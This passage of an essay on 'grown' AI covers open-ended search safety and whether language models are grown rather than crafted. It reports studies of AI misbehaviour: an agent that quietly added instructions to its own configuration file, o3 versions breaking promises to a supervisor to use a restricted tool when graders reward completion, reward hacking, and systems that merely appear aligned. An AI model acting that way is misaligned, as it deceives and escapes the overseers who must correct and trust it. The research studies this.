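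Testing the finished agents restricts the search less, because it rejects only agents that fail, but it can miss rare failures. If an agent fails in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). It takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and this holds only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet. Ofria's programs got past a test that did not resemble the situations they normally met. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the same point about rare failures in evolving AI systems. As these systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their phenotypes, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out even when people control the breeding.

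Tests work best when the designer can watch the agent as well as its score. Watching exposed Krcah's pole-shaped creatures, and checking every case showed that Hodjat's multiplexer solution was correct. A designer who threw out anything suspicious would have lost this unusually compact solution.

### Steering growth as it happens

Another approach is to let development run and push it in a chosen direction. The researchers who tried to mislead the lizard's cells had more success when they changed the state of every living cell a little at each step. They multiplied the 16 numbers in each cell by a trained 16 × 16 table *A*. One table removed the tail, and others removed legs or changed the colour. When the treatment stopped, the lizard grew back to normal. They could also adjust its strength with

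*A*ₖ = *kA* + (1 − *k*)*I*,

where *I* is the table that leaves the numbers unchanged. At *k* = 0 nothing happens, at *k* = 1 the tail disappears, and values in between leave part of it. Negative values produced a longer tail, although nobody had trained the table to do that. Further from the trained range, the lizard became unstable and eventually grew without limit. Combining the tables for "no tail" and "no legs" mostly worked, but the lizard also began to drift up or down the grid.

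Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, steer the growth rule instead. They took the idea from the biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who showed in 1917 that stretching a grid drawn over one species of fish can give the shape of another. Their cells' shared network has 12,416 parameters, and changing them in an uncoordinated way usually ruins the picture. To alter the width, they add to each table of weights a correction

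Δ*W*ᵢⱼ = β*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ,

where *a* and *b* are trained lists with one number per row and one per column. A table of 96 × 96 weights has 9,216 entries, but the lists for it contain only 192 numbers. Both tables together need 320, or 2.6% of the network. The strength β is proportional to the logarithm of the change in width, so doubling and halving the width use equal and opposite corrections.

Hartl and colleagues trained one correction for width and another for height on a single picture, a blue fish. The corrections also worked at sizes outside the training range and on other pictures, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher. This is good evidence that a small, coordinated change can control a whole grown pattern. But the networks that grew these patterns all shared the same basic weights, and the researchers don't expect a correction to transfer between networks trained separately. They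 also didn't find a similar correction that generalised when they tried to make networks regenerate that previously couldn't.

Other researchers build the controls in from the start. *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) trains the growth rule together with a code for each goal, so that changing the code in the cells changes what they do. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) gives the cells several rules to choose from at random. Making one rule a hundred times less likely gave a picture with smaller, rounder cells. These methods reduce novelty little while nobody uses the controls, but each control moves the agent only in a direction that somebody has already found. Nearly all the tests involve pictures, and an agent's behaviour could be much harder to steer.

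### Stopping plasticity

Switching off plasticity after testing fixes the agent's weights, so learning can no longer change the network that was tested. There is little evidence about how much safer this makes grown agents. There is clearer evidence that it makes them less adaptable. Najarro and Risi's walkers with fixed weights were almost useless on an unfamiliar body, while the ones that learned could still walk. But the fixed-weight walkers had evolved that way, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone froze a learning walker's weights after it had learned to walk.

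Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Palm and colleagues' networks with a built-in memory adapted to new bodies without changing any weights. To stop all change, a designer would also have to clear or limit the memory. In a neural cellular automaton, that would mean stopping the cells' updates, which would end its ability to repair itself. Freezing sacrifices the most when the agent was built to produce unforeseen behaviour during its life, and very little when it has a fixed task in familiar surroundings.

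### The debate over open-ended search

People who run an open-ended search want results they didn't foresee, so they can't simply suppress surprises. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) attribute part of the difficulty to designers' indirect control of the search. For example, a designer who hopes for intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, and get agents that pursue food. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy or distributing research funds. Scientists who work freely may discover new weapons along with new medicines, but they may discover very little if a central agency chooses every project and restricts what they share.

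People can reshape animals that evolution has already produced. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. Breeders could inspect each generation and choose the parents of the next, but nobody had that control over the toads.

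Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue for firmer limits in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Under the definition they use, an open-ended system keeps producing things that become harder to predict for an observer with fixed knowledge, but the observer can learn to predict them better by studying the system's earlier products. A safety test relies on what the observer knows at the time. It may correctly find that the next agent's risk is acceptable even if a later agent's risk exceeds the limit, so no single test can approve everything the system will ever produce. They cite a report that OpenClaw, a software agent built on a large language model, scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

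Sheth and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the system runs. They also propose keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe, and setting a "complexity budget" that limits how much each new product can differ from the last. They argue that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. The trade-off is plausible, but they don't prove that it always holds. Stovold's identity numbers made growth more reliable and also led to new behaviour.

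The argument against strict limits is that any strict enough to work would defeat the purpose of growing agents this way. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* favours open-ended systems, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to direct one towards a goal effectively while keeping it open-ended. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites an argument by Lehman and others that open-ended evolution prepares living things for situations nobody could have listed beforehand. Ecoffet and colleagues add that much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because people don't devote themselves to maximising reproduction. Tying what an agent wants tightly to the score could prevent good departures from it as well as bad ones.

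How much a limit restricts novelty depends on what it limits. A permanent cap on genome length leaves a finite number of genomes, so novelty must eventually end, though that could take a very long time. Limiting the size of each step needn't end it. On the website Picbreeder, Stanley was breeding pictures of an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few small changes later, he had a picture of a car. Nobody had foreseen the car, so small steps don't guarantee a safe result. They mainly give people time to inspect each stage and stop. When locality is low, meaning that small genetic changes can cause large changes in the agent, the designer may have to grow an agent to find out how large a step it is.

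Supporters of open-ended search also have a reason to want oversight. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't learn from it, so by the definition above the system is no longer open-ended for them.

How well people can predict and control the results depends largely on who controls the outer loop. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, in which the systems reproduce and compete on their own. Sims worked as a breeder, while Tierra was an ecosystem. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises their proposals, which include controlling replication and selecting against deception. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but calls their view of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues reply that the possible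 harm is too great to wait for certainty. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve is great enough to require such controls.

Choosing which AI systems reproduce gives people only partial control over the results. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people can decide which of an AI's proposed successors to run, but not which ones it proposes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The procedure that stores these agents and picks the parents stays fixed, and the paper leaves changing it to future work. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people restrict the replication of AI systems they judge to be pursuing their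 own ends. Strong enough restrictions can make it advantageous for a system to be aligned with people, but a system could also succeed by merely appearing aligned to whoever is judging it. Ofria's programs did something similar on a small scale, until he judged them by how fast they actually spread.

Ecoffet and colleagues made few firm recommendations in 2020 because there was too little evidence, so they proposed experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Another is to have a search look for as many different robot behaviours as it can without ever trying one that hits a wall. Comparing the number it finds with and without that rule would measure how much the rule reduces novelty.

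## Are today's large AI models specified in this way?

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, also comes from a fairly short program that doesn't list what the model should do. The program specifies an architecture (the arrangement of neurons and connections before training), a learning rule that adjusts the weights using gradients, and an objective that scores the results. Together these resemble a genome that specifies wiring, a way of learning and a reward. The computer and its software libraries act as the decoder, and the trained network is the phenotype.

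In the first stage, pretraining, the network reads text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and training reduces the average of

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs only 1. The formula doesn't mention grammar or arithmetic, but a network that has learned some of each will predict text better. In later stages, known as post-training, developers train the network on examples of good answers. They often add reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores the network's own attempts.

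### Counting the code, the network and the text

Commercial developers rarely publish their training programs, but Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is open and small enough to count. Willison (2025), in *13th October 2025*, put it at around 8,000 lines of code, including a web page for chatting with the finished model. At 40 characters a line, that is about 320 kilobytes. According to the project's own description, *nanochat*, a version that cost about $800 to train has 1.9 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 3.8 gigabytes, so the network is about 12,000 times larger than the code.

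Nanochat relies on PyTorch, a much larger library for building and training networks. But people use PyTorch for networks of every kind, so it contains little of this design. Karpathy has also written a minimal version of the whole method in 200 lines of Python with no libraries, though it is far less efficient.

The training text is much larger than either the code or the network. This version of nanochat learned from 38 billion tokens. At four bytes each, they take up 152 gigabytes, which is 40 times the size of the network and almost half a million times the size of the code.

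Nanochat performs far below current models, and stronger models use much more text. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers published their training code and data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the 7-billion-parameter version, 150 billion for a middle stage and 45 billion for post-training. This text takes up about 24.5 terabytes. The network takes up 14 gigabytes at the two-byte precision reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), so the text is about 1,750 times larger. At the reported speed of 7,700 tokens per second, a single processor would need more than 24 years for pretraining alone.

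### In what sense is the specification compact?

The code that people write for a large model is compact and specifies almost none of the model's behaviour. In that sense, the model resembles a grown agent.

The complete specification of a large AI model, consisting of its training code, text and random seeds, is not compact. If training is deterministic, the description length of the weights is at most the combined length of all three. This limit is useless for Olmo, because listing the weights takes 14 gigabytes, and the text would be 175 times that size even if compression made it ten times smaller. The human genome, by contrast, is far smaller than a list of the brain's connections.

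It is fair to count the text as part of a language model's specification, though nobody counts an animal's experience as part of its genome, because nearly all the model's abilities depend on the text. Animals can do a good deal before they have had much experience, but an untrained network with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would pick the right next token only about once in 128,000 tries.

The text also describes behaviour. People wrote much of it, and it records how they argue, apologise and write programs. Post-training data can describe behaviour more directly. SmolTalk2, a collection used for another open model, includes exercises in following instructions and questions based on school mathematics problems. Nobody wrote code for the resulting abilities, but the data contains examples of many of them.

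Reinforcement learning adds experience that isn't in the pretraining text. A short program can generate millions of problems and check the answers, much as the games did for DiscoRL. But for language models this stage usually starts from a pretrained network, and *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works partly by selecting among strategies already present in the pretraining data. It can also match different strategies to different problems, so a varied pretraining set gives it more strategies to choose from.

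### The argument from evolution

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". They argue that engineers understand the process that produces a model but not the billions of numbers that make it up, so they can't be sure what the model will pursue. Human evolution is one of their main examples. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but people have since invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy.

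Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the first careful version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in and the cap itself does no searching. Training is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also one, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The programmers choose the objective used in training but not the one inside the network, which is whatever happened to produce good scores.

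A process that selects for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. Their example is evolution, which selects organisms, roughly speaking, for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just follow habits that evolution has selected. Humans also plan, but few plan to make their genes more common, and some decide not to have children.

They also describe how this could happen in a network. Suppose an agent is trained to find the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same score. If the doors are later changed to blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the second agent will head for the red objects, just as skilfully as before.

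Hubinger and colleagues didn't rest their case on evolution. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One example can show that such a mismatch is possible, but not how likely it is in a language model.

### What corresponds to evolution?

Quintin Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that training a network isn't much like evolution. He was mainly disputing a forecast that AI systems' abilities will suddenly improve much faster than training improves them, as human civilisation outpaced evolution. But the objection is also relevant to goals, because it changes which parts of the two processes correspond.

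| In nature | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | People's search for better training programs |
| Genome | The network's weights | The training program |
| Learning in one lifetime | What the model works out while in use | Training |

Pope favours the comparison in the last column. The animals in one generation together take many billions of learning steps, then die, and what they learned is lost. Their reproductive success only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Evolution therefore shapes a brain indirectly, through a genome that was fixed before the brain learned anything. Gradient training changes the network itself at every step, and the network keeps the changes.

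On this view, people's indifference to spreading their genes is weak evidence about AI. The brain has no signal for how common a person's genes are, so people could not have learned to care about it. A better comparison is between what people want and their innate rewards, such as food, warmth and company. Those match more closely, though not perfectly, since people also diet and fast.

The environment also changes at a different stage. A city dweller's brain learned in the city, although the genome that specified it evolved in a different environment. The agent that learned to seek red things had finished training before the doors turned blue. Developers can also choose the training data and test the network at any stage, and evolution can't do either.

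### How much control do developers gain?

Developers can change every weight in a model, but that doesn't mean they can choose its goal. Training changes the weights in response to a score, and an agent that seeks doors gets the same score as one that seeks red things until someone includes a blue door. Pope's objection shows that developers have better tools than evolution had, but they still have to know what to test.

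Choosing the data also gives developers less control than one might expect. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from examples written by another model, its "teacher". These included confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test. For both traits, the researchers could remove certain small sets of prompts without removing the trait. Having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed the trait. Developers can therefore influence such traits through the data, but deleting the examples that look responsible may not remove them.

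*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Some of what an animal learns outlasts it, as when a young songbird copies its tutor's song. If this criticism is right, human evolution and AI training differ less sharply than Pope suggests, although most of what an animal learns probably still dies with it.

Pope's objection seems right about the structure of the two processes, and it greatly weakens the case for using human evolution to predict what AI will do. It doesn't refute the red-doors example, which doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution. Hubinger himself thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones (writing as evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

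### Testing what a model pursues

Experiments on the models themselves are better evidence than either analogy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

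Their method was to change the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a particular style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style in the first copy − rate in the second.

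If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that one set of documents wouldn't be enough because a model told only that its grader likes a style might adopt it for other reasons. It might assume users like the style too, or the documents might simply have brought the style to mind.

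The comparison used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then received a task it could complete only by using that tool.

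| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so its honesty in this test seems to have depended heavily on which behaviour it predicted would earn reward.

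Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, such as HalfCheetah's tumbling. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives another example of reward hacking, a boat in a video game that spins round to earn points. The boat has no concept of a reward, so it is not reward-seeking. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. A model can also do both. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

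These results come mainly from one training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it suggests the effect depends on the model or its training. The o3 study also doesn't show how much reward-seeking would remain after safety training, or whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

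The o3 results support Hubinger and colleagues' general warning that good scores don't show what a model pursues. They fit the story about human evolution less well, because humans mostly ignore what evolution selected them for, whereas the late version of o3 paid more attention to what training rewarded. It was closer to an animal that works out what will increase its fitness and does that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one kind of fitness-seeking, a wider class of motives. The danger with such a model is that the grader may reward something the developers don't want, or may be absent.

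### Which traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning may resemble evolution in another way. The network makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation of this kind from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of attempts, its log-odds are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

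*L* changes in proportion to the behaviour's advantage, which is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, so *L* is about −4.6, and its advantage raises *L* by 0.05 with each training batch. It will appear in half of attempts after 92 batches and in 99% after 184.

The Beam researchers fitted one constant to a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They also used the same constant, with measurements made before reinforcement learning began, to predict whether a particular misbehaviour would spread or die out under different rewards.

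A trait can spread without being favoured itself. Selecting animals for one trait often changes others, which Russell Lande described in 1979 with the equation Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*, where *z̄* lists the average traits, *β* is the selection on each one and *G* records how the traits vary together. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a similar equation for the start of reinforcement learning. On a set of mathematics problems, the equation predicted that answers would get longer, even though longer answers to the same problem tended to receive less reward. When the prompt asked for a direct answer within 32 tokens, it predicted shorter answers, and by the fifth training step answers had shrunk to 8 tokens.

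In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework, the "trait selection decomposition", which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work in many environments.

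An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why this could happen. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn rewards in every environment, unlike a trick that suits only one, and success in one environment can strengthen the habit in the others. In the model, the rarer the habit is at first, the more environments there must be for it to become dominant. The model unrealistically assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task one way doesn't help with doing it the other way.

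This work shows that the mathematics of selection can apply to a network even if Pope is right that training is more like a lifetime than like evolution. But the equations describe how often a trait appears, whether that trait is a goal, a habit or the length of an answer. They can't show that a model has goals of its own, or that its goals will differ from the training objective the way people's goals differ from reproduction.

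Varying the training tasks is one of the better remedies for learned shortcuts. Adding blue doors to the mazes, for example, would stop an agent from relying on red. But if the prediction about variety holds for the largest models, the added variety could also make them more likely to work out what the grader is scoring, because that strategy succeeds with doors of any colour.
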